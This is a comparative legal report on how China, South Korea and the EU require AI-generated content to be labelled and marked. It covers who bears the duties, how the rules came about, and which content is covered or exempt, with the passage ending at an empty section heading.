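# Transparency and watermarking rules for AI-generated content in South Korea, China and the European Union compared

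## The three sets of rules and how they came about

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound and video that people often cannot tell from human work or recordings of real events. China, South Korea and the European Union have each responded with binding rules that require businesses to disclose such content. The Chinese rules took effect on 1 September 2025, the Korean rules on 22 January 2026 and the European rules on 2 August 2026, with the deadline for one European duty extended to 2 December 2026. Each set of rules includes both binding and advisory documents. China prescribes the exact form of a label in binding law, while Korea and the EU leave it largely to official advice.

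### A label for people, a mark for software

A company that runs an image generator can mark its pictures as AI-generated in two ways. It can add a visible label, which is a sign that people can see or, in a sound clip, hear, such as "AI-generated" printed in a corner of the picture. It can also put a machine-readable mark in the file, which software can read but people normally do not notice. Cropping the corner removes the label but may leave the mark intact. If a picture carries only the mark, viewers get no notice that it is AI-generated until a phone, a browser or a website reads the mark and displays the result.

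Machine-readable marks take two main forms. One is metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as who made the picture and when. A screenshot of the flooded station creates a new file without the original's metadata.

A watermark is an imperceptible pattern in the content itself, in this case the picture's pixels. It can survive a screenshot, but how much further editing it can survive depends on the technique.

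A detector checks content for a machine-readable mark. If it finds none in a picture, the picture may still be AI-generated, because the generator may never have added a mark or someone may have removed it.

This report uses "watermark" only in the narrower sense. In everyday speech the word also means the visible logo across a stock photograph, and press coverage of AI laws often uses it for any label.

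In the unofficial English translation archived by AGORA, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), Article 3 of China's Labelling Measures distinguishes "explicit labels", which users can clearly perceive, from "implicit labels", which are added to the file data by technical means and which users do not easily notice. Article 5 requires the implicit label in the file's metadata but only encourages watermarks.

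### China: a labelling duty older than the Labelling Measures

China's duty to label AI-generated content dates from 10 January 2023, when the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services took effect. "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for algorithms that generate or alter text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes. Article 16 requires a technical mark on the output, and Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where the output might confuse or mislead the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover chatbots, image generators and similar services offered to the public, and refer providers to the deep synthesis rules for labelling.

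Neither text specified what a label should look like or what information a mark should contain. In February 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, listed stronger labelling of AI content among the tasks of its yearly enforcement campaign. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, two documents that specify the missing details followed three weeks later, on 14 March: the Labelling Measures, which the regulator issued with three other agencies, and the Labelling Standard, GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September 2025, which gave businesses a little under six months to prepare.

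The Labelling Measures must be read together with the deep synthesis rules of 2023. Article 4 of the Measures requires a visible label wherever a service falls under Article 17 of the deep synthesis rules, and Article 5 ties the machine-readable mark to Article 16 of the same rules. The Measures place duties on platforms, app stores and users as well as on the companies that generate content. They contain no penalties of their own, and under Article 13 the authorities deal with violations under existing laws and rules.

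The Labelling Standard contains the detailed technical requirements of the Chinese regime, and these are legally binding. The prefix "GB" denotes a mandatory national standard, while "GB/T" denotes a recommended one. Article 11 of the Measures separately requires service providers to follow mandatory standards when they label content.

The stated purpose of China's labelling rules, in Article 1, is to promote the healthy development of AI, standardise labelling, protect the lawful rights and interests of citizens and organisations, and preserve the public interest. Of the three, only China has a legal instrument devoted entirely to labelling. Korea and the EU each put their duties in one article of a general AI law.

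### South Korea: one article in a law to promote AI

In December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, whose full English title is "Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust". Earlier that year, a scandal had broken out over AI-made sexual images, mostly of under-age girls, that users shared on the messaging service Telegram. False pictures also circulated during the 2025 presidential election, while the government was preparing to apply the Act. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) describes AI-generated photographs that showed the candidate Lee Jae Myung bowing to a statue of Mao Zedong. The AI Basic Act requires disclosure but does not address either problem directly. Other statutes punish people who make sexual deepfakes and ban election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote.

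Disclosure is also a small part of the Act. According to Lee, Korean lawmakers like to stress that 80 to 90% of it concerns promoting industry. Its stated purpose is to protect people's rights, interests and dignity, and to improve their quality of life and the country's competitiveness, by laying a basis for sound AI development and trust in AI. The transparency duties in Article 31 require AI business operators (firms that develop AI or use it to offer products or services) to tell users about the AI and to label what it generates.

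The Act left much of the detail to an Enforcement Decree, a binding government regulation one level below the statute. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is in charge of the Act, had planned to publish a draft by the end of June 2025 but released one with 34 provisions on 8 September. It published an updated draft on 12 November, at the start of a 40-day public comment period. The National Assembly amended the Act in December, a few weeks before it was due to take effect. In a Startup Alliance survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups that month, 98% did not feel ready to comply. At least one lawmaker had proposed delaying the whole Act until January 2029. The government kept 22 January 2026 as the start date for both the Act and the Decree, but added a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines.

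Five sets of non-binding guidelines rank below the Decree. The legal publisher Chambers and Partners reports that the ministry first released them in September 2025 and revised them for about four months in response to comments. The AI Transparency Guidelines, which explain Article 31, changed the most. The final version makes clear that the duties fall on businesses, not on people who merely use an AI service. It also allows more flexible labelling for content that stays inside a service than for content that users download or share.

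Korea does not require invisible watermarks on all AI content, though this is often claimed. Inside a chatbot, a game or a virtual world, a logo, a pop-up or a notice in the interface may be enough, as the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* explains to American exporters. Even Lee, whose work is careful, writes at one point that the Act "requires watermarks on AI-generated content", although she writes "watermarks or other labeling" when describing the September draft. People probably tend to drop "or other labeling" when they repeat the requirement.

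The guidelines are the easiest of the Korean layers to change, and the ministry has signalled that it will change them. It announced a task force, starting in February 2026, to keep both the Act and the guidelines under review. A company that designs its labels around the current guidelines is following official advice, but that advice may change.

### The European Union: a binding article and two aids to reading it

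The EU's rules on AI-generated content are in paragraphs 2 and 4 of Article 50 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, the Act applies directly in every member state without a national law. Under paragraph 2, providers, the firms that develop AI systems and place them on the market, must mark the output in a machine-readable format. Under paragraph 4, deployers, who use such systems professionally, must label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest.

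The purpose of the AI Act, stated in Article 1(1), is to improve the internal market, promote trustworthy AI and support innovation while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, notes that the drafters of the EU Code adopted this purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page gives a narrower aim for Article 50, which is that people should know when they are dealing with AI or its output so that they can judge how far to trust what they see.

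#### The amendment of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, days before Article 50 of the AI Act was due to apply, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. It took effect three days later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls it the first substantive amendment to the Act. Most of the attention went to its postponement of the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The start date for Article 50 remained 2 August 2026, with one exception.

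The exception concerns generative systems already on the market before 2 August. Under the new Article 111(4), as published on EUR-Lex, their providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2). The legislators said this would let the firms adapt without disrupting the market. The extra time covered only the machine-readable mark, so a deployer who published a deepfake on 3 August had to label it, however old the system that made it. Systems launched on or after 2 August had to mark their output from the first day. Nobody has to go back and label content generated before 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

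The transition has now ended. On the day it ended, Jarovsky (2026) pointed out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a separate ban also took effect, on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The two rules are easy to confuse in the news, but Article 5 of the AI Act bans these systems outright, whereas Article 50 permits AI-generated content and requires its disclosure.

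#### How the EU Code came about

Article 50(2) requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but it does not specify a technique. The AI Act provides for codes of practice to explain how to meet these requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* records that on 4 September 2025 the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, invited interested organisations to help write one. Six independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states contributed over three rounds of consultation.

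The drafting was split between two groups, one for providers and one for deployers, and the finished EU Code has the same two sections. The first draft appeared on 17 December 2025. The second followed on 5 March 2026, and the headline of the news service Agence Europe's report, *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*, indicates that it loosened the rules for providers. The Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Code prescribes several layers of marking at once for providers, beginning with digitally signed metadata. The drafters kept roughly to their seven-month timetable, but it left only 53 days between the final Code and the date on which Article 50 began to apply.

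A code of practice is of little use to its signatories until it has been officially assessed. The European Commission gave a favourable opinion on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, gave its own assessment on 9 July, according to the law firm Morais Leitão. Companies could sign earlier, but their signatures were conditional on this outcome. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. By 18 November the Commission counted 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers.

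The Commission tells signatories that they may rely on the EU Code to demonstrate compliance anywhere in the Union, and it promises them "legal certainty". Under Recital 41 of the AI Omnibus, however, codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. Such a presumption requires an authority to treat a product as lawful if its maker has followed a recognised standard, until someone proves otherwise. The AI Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such a code by a formal legal act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission can still impose common rules of its own, but only if it finds a code inadequate.

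The benefit of signing therefore lies mostly in how a company will be supervised. The authorities intend to focus on whether signatories keep to the EU Code. A company that doesn't sign breaks no law, but it has to show by other means that its marks and labels satisfy Article 50. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* warns that such a company may face more requests for information and may have to compare its own measures with those in the Code, point by point. Although the Code is voluntary, even firms that decline to sign may therefore be measured against it.

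#### The EU Guidelines

The EU Code covers how to mark and label content. The EU Guidelines, the Commission's own interpretation of Article 50, cover who has to do so and for which content. The Commission published a draft of the Guidelines on 8 May 2026 and the final text on 20 July, thirteen days before the article applied. Formally, the decision of 20 July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), only approved the text, a step that usually precedes adoption while translators prepare the other language versions. On the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, the Commission describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages, but gives no separate adoption date.

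The EU Guidelines do not bind courts or companies, but they carry more weight than ordinary advice because Article 99 of the AI Act requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set and enforce penalties.

### Timeline, 2023 to early 2027

| Date | Jurisdiction | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2023 | China | The deep synthesis rules take effect |
| 15 August 2023 | China | The generative AI rules take effect |
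| 1 August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force; Article 50 does not yet apply |
| December 2024 | South Korea | The National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act |
| 14 March 2025 | China | Regulators release the Labelling Measures and the Labelling Standard |
| 1 September 2025 | China | The Labelling Measures and the Labelling Standard take effect |
| 4 September 2025 | EU | The AI Office invites participants to help draft the EU Code |
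| 8 September 2025 | South Korea | The ministry releases the first draft of the Enforcement Decree |
| December 2025 | South Korea | The National Assembly amends the AI Basic Act |
| 22 January 2026 | South Korea | The AI Basic Act and the Enforcement Decree take effect |
| 10 June 2026 | EU | The Commission publishes the final EU Code |
| 8–9 July 2026 | EU | The Commission and the AI Board find the EU Code adequate |
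| 20 July 2026 | EU | The Commission publishes the EU Guidelines |
| 27 July 2026 | EU | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Article 50 begins to apply |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | The transition for the marking duty ends for older systems |
| 22 January 2027 | South Korea | Earliest date on which the grace period can end |

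## Who must label: developers, businesses, platforms and users

Several parties usually handle a realistic AI video before anyone watches it. For example, a clip might show a real railway station under water in a flood that never happened. One company developed the video model, and another built it into an app and listed the app in an app store. A user then generated the clip with the app and posted it on a video platform. China, South Korea and the EU all impose duties on the company that runs the app, but their rules differ for nearly everyone else involved.

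The table shows who has a duty for this clip, assuming that it is realistic enough to fall under each law.

| Party | China (Labelling Measures) | South Korea (AI Basic Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No separate duty; Articles 4 and 5 if it runs a generation service itself | An AI business operator under Article 2(7), but its share of the labelling duty is unclear if another firm runs the app | No duty for a model alone |
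| Company that runs the app | Visible label (Article 4) and machine-readable mark (Article 5) | Advance notice and label (Article 31) | Machine-readable mark (Article 50(2)) |
| Private person who posts | Must declare and label the clip (Article 10) | No duty | No duty (Article 2(10)) |
| Business that posts | Must declare and label the clip (Article 10) | No duty under the ministry's guidance, if it only uses the output | Must label a deepfake (Article 50(4)) |
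| Platform | Must check and label (Article 6) | No duty for showing the clip | No duty under Article 50 for hosting |
| App store | Must check the app's labelling materials (Article 7) | No specific duty | No specific duty in Article 50 |

### The developer and the app

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems, not to AI models. The model is the trained component that generates content, such as a video, and the system is the finished product that people use, such as an app. A company that supplies only the model therefore has no duty under Article 50, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission still encourages model developers to build in marking, because this makes compliance easier for companies that build on their models. For models that present a "systemic risk", marking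 may also count towards the risk reduction that Article 55 requires.

The company behind the app is a provider. Article 3(3) defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. The provider must have the machine-readable mark working by the time the app goes on the market. If another company retrains the system and relaunches it under its own brand, that company becomes the provider of a new system, and the original provider remains responsible for the old one.

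In China, the company that runs the app has to add both the visible label and the machine-readable mark. According to the translation archived by AGORA, it must also explain its labelling methods in the user agreement (Article 8) and submit material on labelling when it files its algorithm with the authorities or undergoes a safety assessment (Article 12). Under Article 9, the company may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and the user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The company must keep the relevant logs for at least six months after doing so.

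*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, by the newsletter author ocpl, counts model developers among the parties liable under China's rules. That description covers the whole framework China has built since 2019. The Labelling Measures do not mention model developers, so a developer has duties under Articles 4 and 5 only if it also runs a generation service.

The Korean Act divides AI business operators into AI developers, which develop AI and provide it to others, and AI-using business operators, which offer products or services built on a developer's AI. One company can be both. *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, gives OpenAI, with ChatGPT, as an example of a developer and Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on AI models, as an example of an AI-using operator.

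Article 31 requires "AI business operators" to label but doesn't specify which kind. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, reads the ministry's rules and guidelines as giving the duty to AI-using operators. Shin & Kim likewise write that it falls on operators that ultimately deliver AI products or services to end users. But in the firm's example of software that makes film actors look younger, both the developer of the technology and the company that sells it to film-makers as a service have to comply. For the flooded-station clip, the company that runs the app clearly has a duty, but it is less certain whether the model developer shares it.

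The uncertainty grows with the number of companies involved. For example, a developer may supply a model to a software firm that builds a chatbot for a city government to offer residents. 정 (2026), a researcher at the Korean organisation Startup Alliance, asks in *AI기본법 ‘표시의무’, 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* which of them has to label the output, and warns that companies could either duplicate each other's work or each leave it to the others. 정 proposes giving the main responsibility to the operator in direct contact with the end user, while taking into account how much influence the companies further up the chain have.

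### The person or business that posts the clip

China places the broadest duty on people who post. Article 10 of the Labelling Measures requires anyone who publishes AI-generated content through a platform, whether a private individual or a broadcaster, to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The same article forbids any organisation or individual to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or to supply others with tools for doing so. Someone who crops the label off the flooded-station clip to pass it off as real would break the rules even if someone else generated the clip.

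In the EU, a business that makes the clip and posts it is a deployer and must label it under Article 50(4). Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity", and the European Commission gives the example of individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The exemption applies regardless of audience size, but the Commission treats freelance work and any activity that brings regular economic benefit as professional. A YouTuber who earns a steady income from AI videos is therefore very probably a deployer.

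When an animator or journalist uses an AI tool for their company, the deployer is the company, not the employee. The company is still the deployer if it hires freelancers to do the work under its control. If a business orders an advertisement from an agency and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI, the business is not a deployer, but the agency normally would be.

The private exemption leaves a gap in the EU rules. Under Article 50, the company that runs the app only has to add a machine-readable mark, and a private person who posts the clip doesn't have to label it, so nobody has to tell viewers with a visible label that the flood is fake. The European Commission notes that providers must add the machine-readable mark even to a deepfake made for a family Christmas card.

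In Korea, professional creators are exempt too. Shin & Kim explain that a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora is a user, not an AI business operator, and so has no duty under the Act. The same applies to a film producer who uses AI-generated effects in a film. According to Park's summary, the ministry's guidance excludes businesses that use AI internally to develop their own products and those that sell the results of AI use as products or services. An advertising agency that delivers a finished AI-made commercial seems to fall into the second group, but in the EU it would be a deployer.

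An effects studio is harder to classify. It is an AI business operator if it offers film-makers an AI service, such as making actors look younger, but it looks more like a user if it uses AI to make a scene and delivers the finished footage. Some studios will do both for the same client, and Shin & Kim advise assessing each case individually. Similarly, a game company is an AI business operator if its game generates content or dialogue while people play, but it has a good argument that it is a user if it only used AI to draw the scenery before release.

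### Platforms and app stores

Only China makes platforms responsible for labelling what other people upload. Article 6 requires platforms to check uploads for marks and other signs of AI generation, label what they find and give users a way to declare AI content. Under Article 7, before listing an app, app stores must ask whether the app provides generative AI services and, if so, check the material on how it labels its output. The provider of a video generator may therefore have to show its labelling arrangements to both the authorities and the app store.

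Under the EU AI Act, a platform or broadcaster that only distributes a clip made by someone else is not a deployer, because it had no authority over the use of the AI system. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms and broadcasters to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content. They are not liable under the AI Act if they don't, but they may be under other laws. Large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Media rules may require a broadcaster to label a privately made deepfake, but labelling it does not make the broadcaster a deployer under the AI Act.

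Deployers cannot rely entirely on this arrangement. A company that labels its clip should also take proportionate steps, for instance through its contracts with distributors, to keep the label visible when the audience first sees the clip. A platform may therefore have a contractual duty to preserve the label even if it has no duty of its own under Article 50.

In Korea, a streaming service that shows a film with AI effects has no labelling duty. Article 31 does not mention app stores either, although the ministry treats companies that resell AI products as AI-using operators. A store that only lists an app for download is not reselling it, but a store that sells AI services in its own name could count as a reseller.

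### Two meanings of "user"

"User" can mean the person who types a request into a video app or anyone who uses a video platform, including viewers. Viewers may need a label to learn that the flooded-station clip is AI-generated, which the person who made it already knows.

The Korean Act defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service. This covers a person who makes a clip with an AI app, but not a viewer who has never opened the app. Park calls the viewer an "affected person", and the Act protects affected persons only in its provisions on impact assessment. Article 31(3) requires notice in a form that "users" can clearly recognise. Read literally, this requires the company that runs the app to inform only the person who made the clip, who already knows that it is AI-generated. The ministry's guidelines partly fix this by requiring companies to label or mark the file itself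 when it leaves the app, so that the information can stay with it.

Businesses can be users as well. Park illustrates this with hiring software. One company develops the software (the provider, in EU terms), a start-up resells it (the distributor), a third company buys it and uses it to choose staff (the deployer), and someone applies for a job there (the affected person). The EU Act protects the applicant, but in the ministry's reading of the Korean Act the hiring company is the user, so the law protects that company and not the applicant.

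Translation adds to the confusion. "AI-using business operator" sounds like "user", but the two have opposite positions under the Korean Act. As Lee points out, the Korean categories also do not correspond to "provider" and "deployer" in the EU Act, although Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) translates "AI-using business operator" as "AI deployer". In the ministry's reading, most deployers under the EU Act would be users under the Korean Act. A company that assumes the terms match may wrongly conclude that it has a duty in Korea.

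The ministry's reading may not last. Its guidelines do not bind the courts, and Park argues that the statute's wording supports the opposite reading. The Act defines AI-using operators as those who offer products or services "by use of" AI from a developer, which seems to describe business users better than developers or resellers. If a court agreed, the film producer could lose its exemption. Park is a member of the presidential council on AI strategy, which has asked the ministry to change the protected group from "users" to "affected persons" and to divide the duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. Park was unsure how many of these changes would be in the ministry's final amendment bill.

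China's Labelling Measures apply the word "users" both to people who can perceive a visible label (Article 3) and to people who publish content (Article 10). The double meaning causes fewer problems there because Article 10 specifies what people who publish must do.

### Companies and content from abroad

The company that runs an app may be in California, and the person who posts a clip may be in a different country from the people who watch it.

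Article 4 of the Korean Act extends the law to activities abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, notes that foreign companies without a Korean address must also appoint a domestic representative if they are large enough. Shin & Kim list the thresholds under Article 36. A company needs a representative if any one of the following applies:

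- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $670 million at the exchange rate Park uses);
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.7 million);
- it had more than 1 million Korean users a day, on average, over the last three months of the previous year;
- the authorities have already fined it for violating a corrective order.

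A company that needs a representative and fails to appoint one risks a fine. The thresholds affect only the need for a representative, so a small foreign video app can fall below all of them and still have to label its output. As Shin & Kim describe them, the representative's tasks concern safety reports and high-impact AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and do not include labelling.

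Foreign companies also have to decide which copies of a clip to label. 정 asks whether a global service must label output only for people in Korea, and whether it can reliably identify them by their IP addresses. 정 warns that without clear guidance, companies may delay new features in Korea or offer fewer there.

The EU AI Act covers providers that place a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and providers outside the EU whose system's output is used there. Read literally, the second test could cover almost any video generator in the world, since anyone can bring a file into the EU, so the European Commission limits it. If a company does not offer its system in the EU, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of the output there should not be enough to bring the company under Article 50. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can still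 treat the output itself as non-compliant.

The duty applies to deployers outside the EU if they foresee that their content will circulate there, but not if it gets there through channels they could neither foresee nor control. The Commission counts posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as directing or authorising distribution in the EU. So a YouTuber in Seoul who makes a living from realistic Sora videos, though an exempt user in Korea, probably becomes a deployer under EU law by posting them on an open platform. It is unclear how often a European authority would pursue such a case.

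China's rules focus on services offered to its own public. The Labelling Measures contain no article on conduct abroad and take their scope from earlier rules. One of these, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, covers services offered to the public in mainland China and excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A foreign app with no Chinese service may therefore have no duty to label the flooded-station clip. But if someone posts the clip on a Chinese platform, that person must declare it and the platform must check it.

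### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts open-source AI systems from much of the Act, but not from Article 50. The developer of an open-source video generator must therefore ensure that its output is marked, and a business that uses the generator to make deepfakes must label them.

A developer who publishes only a model, a dataset or a software tool under an open-source licence has not released a complete AI system and so has no duty under Article 50, although the European Commission encourages such developers to build in marking. A company that turns the published model into an app becomes the provider. If no such company is involved, a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home may produce an unmarked clip and, as a private person, would not have a deployer's duty to label it.

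The Korean definition of an AI developer covers anyone who develops and provides AI, which could include someone who publishes a model for free download. Such a developer often cannot know who is using the model. Park makes this point about the ministry's guidelines on high-impact AI, which expect developers to pass information and training to the businesses that build on their work. The presidential council wants the ministry to adjust the obligations for downloadable models where the deployers can be identified.

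China's Labelling Measures do not mention open source. Articles 4 and 5 apply to services, so publishing a model without running a service would probably not trigger them. Article 10 covers any organisation or individual, so it could still apply to a developer who publishes software for maliciously removing labels.

### Korean rules for advertisers and election campaigns

Because the AI Basic Act covers only AI business operators, Korea regulates people who publish AI content through other laws. The strictest is Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act, which the National Assembly added in December 2023. In the 90 days before an election, nobody may make, edit, distribute or post a deepfake for campaign purposes, even with a label. Before that period, campaign deepfakes are legal, but whoever makes or posts one must label it. Article 82-8 would cover the flooded-station clip if someone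 used it to campaign against the mayor, but not if they posted it as a prank.

In March 2026, Shin & Kim reported that the National Assembly had received a bill to amend the Network Act, Korea's main law on online services, to make those who publish advertisements responsible for labelling. The firm linked the bill to a weakness in the AI Basic Act, which provides no legal basis for penalising anyone other than an AI business operator for removing a label or mark once content is in circulation. The Network Act amendments were still under discussion at the end of April, when 정 listed them among the overlapping rules that companies had to monitor.

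The Fair Trade Commission, Korea's competition and consumer authority, proposed revising its guidelines on endorsements, which does not require a new statute. Shin & Kim's *AI 가상인물 표시의무를 도입한 『추천·보증 등에 관한 표시·광고심사지침』 개정안 행정예고* (2026) describes the draft, which the commission published on 8 April 2026. If an AI-generated person recommends a product, the advertisement would have to state clearly that this is a "virtual person". The commission was responding to a growing number of social media advertisements in which AI-made doctors and professors recommend health supplements, cosmetics and medical services. It took comments until 28 April, after which its full board was to vote on the text.

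The existing guidelines cover influencers who hide that a company paid them. The revision could therefore apply to YouTubers whom the AI Basic Act treats as users, but only when they advertise.

### Should users be exempt?

According to Park, the Korean ministry excluded business users because it feared a regulatory burden on every industry. Businesses of all kinds now use AI, and a duty on each of them would require much advice and supervision. A company that runs a video app can label every clip automatically before it leaves the app. A few hundred such companies are also easier to supervise than millions of people who post.

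Harmless uses should arguably be exempt from labeling as well. 정 gives the example of camera filters and other personal entertainment, where a label does little to protect anyone. People who see labels everywhere may stop noticing them, even on harmful deepfakes.

Park objects that end users are responsible for most deepfakes, so the AI Basic Act leaves out the most important source of the problem. Park gives no figures, but the objection does not depend on the exact share. An app's label protects viewers only if the person who posts the clip leaves it in place, and the Act does not penalize that person for removing it. App labels also don't help with clips from tools that never add them.

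China closes this gap in law by requiring everyone who posts AI-generated content to label it. But someone who wants people to believe in the flood will not declare that the clip is fake, and ocpl questions whether the breadth of the Chinese rules makes them effective. The duty probably works best on honest people who would otherwise forget to label their posts. It also gives the authorities grounds to act against people who remove a label, which Korean authorities lack.

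The EU's exemption for private use is narrower than Korea's but, like Korea's, does not closely match the risk. A fake scene of a flood can keep passengers away from a station whether a private person or a company made it. The exemption does keep family jokes and homework out of a law on product safety.

Park would have sectoral agencies adapt labelling rules to the most harmful uses, such as sexual deepfakes and content that deceives consumers, voters or investors, rather than impose a general duty on individuals. Korea's election rule and its advertising proposals already follow this pattern. This approach spares most users, but it covers only harms that an agency has foreseen. The flooded-station clip was posted as a prank and doesn't advertise anything or support a candidate, so the person who posted it would still have no duty to label it.

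## Which content is covered, and the exceptions

The people and companies involved in the flooded-station clip, from the company that runs the app to the person who posts the clip, have duties only if the law covers the clip. All three laws cover generative AI output broadly and add a stricter requirement for output that people could mistake for real. They differ in how they define the output subject to this stricter requirement, and even more in their exceptions. The EU has by far the most exceptions, many of which appear only in the EU Guidelines, while China has almost none.

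Only the EU AI Act defines the word "deepfake". Article 31(3) of Korea's AI Basic Act covers output that is hard to tell from reality, which Korean lawyers call deepfakes, but it doesn't use the word. China's Labelling Measures have no such category and rely on a list of services whose output might mislead the public.

### China: a mark on everything, a label on what might mislead

China's machine-readable mark covers more content than its visible label. Article 3 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another English translation of the Labelling Measures, defines AI-generated content as text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes "and other information" made with AI. Article 5 requires the mark in the metadata of files containing such content, including unrealistic content such as a cartoon dragon.

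The visible label depends on the type of service. Article 4 refers to a list in Article 17(1) of the deep synthesis rules, which applies where the service might confuse or mislead the public. The list consists of:

- chatbots, writing assistants and other services that imitate a person in generating or editing text;
- services that generate speech, imitate voices or significantly change the features that identify a speaker;
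- services that generate, swap or manipulate faces, manipulate posture, or otherwise generate images and video of people or significantly change their identifying features;
- services that generate or edit immersive, realistic scenes;
- other services that generate content or significantly change it.

The last category is so open that the list covers almost every generator. The main limit is the condition that the service might confuse or mislead the public, but neither the deep synthesis rules nor the Labelling Measures set a test for that. The provider of a tool that draws only cartoon dragons could argue that its pictures mislead nobody, but Article 17(2) would still require it to offer users a labelling function and tell them about it.

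A platform that finds the mark in a file's metadata must add a visible notice, whether or not the content might mislead anyone. Users must also declare any AI-generated content they post. The dragon may therefore have no visible label when it leaves the app but get one on social media.

The Measures contain no exception for art, satire, source code or text that an editor has checked. Minor editing is not clearly exempt either. The deep synthesis rules cover image enhancement and restoration, so an app that uses AI to repair old photographs appears to need the mark.

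### Copies without a visible label in China

Article 4 requires a visible label in files that users download, copy or export. As an exception, Article 9 lets users request a copy without the label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and they do not have to give a reason. The provider must keep its logs for at least six months, and the logs must include information about who received the copy.

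This exception covers only the visible label. Article 5 has no equivalent exception, so the mark stays in the metadata. An advertising studio can obtain a picture without a visible label for a printed poster, but the provider will have a record of the request. If the studio later posts the picture on a platform, it must declare it as AI-generated. The rule gives professionals the unlabelled material they need and lets the authorities trace misused copies, at least while the logs exist.

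### What providers must mark in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act covers audio, images, video and text. The list is exhaustive, but the European Commission reads each item broadly. Virtual reality counts as video, and a picture that combines a photograph with AI-made parts counts as synthetic. The article can cover single-purpose tools as well as general chatbots. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives voice cloners as an example. The provider of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user) must ensure that any text the agent writes for people to read is marked, but the agent's intermediate reasoning and web requests don't need a mark.

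The article exempts AI that assists with standard editing, AI that does not substantially alter the user's input, and systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. Separately, Article 2(6) excludes from the Act systems built and used solely for scientific research, along with their output.

The two editing exceptions depend mainly on whether the change affects the meaning, style or intent of the content. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

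| Medium | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar, translating, transcribing a conversation | Summarising; rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Images | Minor cropping, removing red-eye, blurring faces, colouring a black-and-white photograph | Adding or removing people in a way that changes the meaning; swapping a face; altering body shape or skin colour |
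| Sound | Reducing noise, evening out volume | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice |
| Video | Limited stabilisation, minor changes of speed | Realistic footage of events that did not happen |

Some of these choices are generous. For example, software that colours an old photograph has to guess the colours, and a wrong guess about a uniform or a flag could mislead a viewer. The Commission also applies the exceptions to each output rather than to the whole system, so the maker of a photo editor has to mark a picture if the user removes a person from it, but not if the user removes red-eye.

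This line can be hard to draw for phone photographs. Meding and Sorge (2024) compare pictures of the moon taken on the same Samsung phone with its "Scene Optimizer" on and off, and discuss group photographs in which software makes everyone smile with open eyes. The EU Guidelines, which came later, exempt sharpening but require a mark on composites that change how a picture represents people, so the group photographs probably need one. The moon photographs are harder to classify because software can make a picture look sharper by adding detail the camera never recorded.

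### Output that the EU Guidelines exclude

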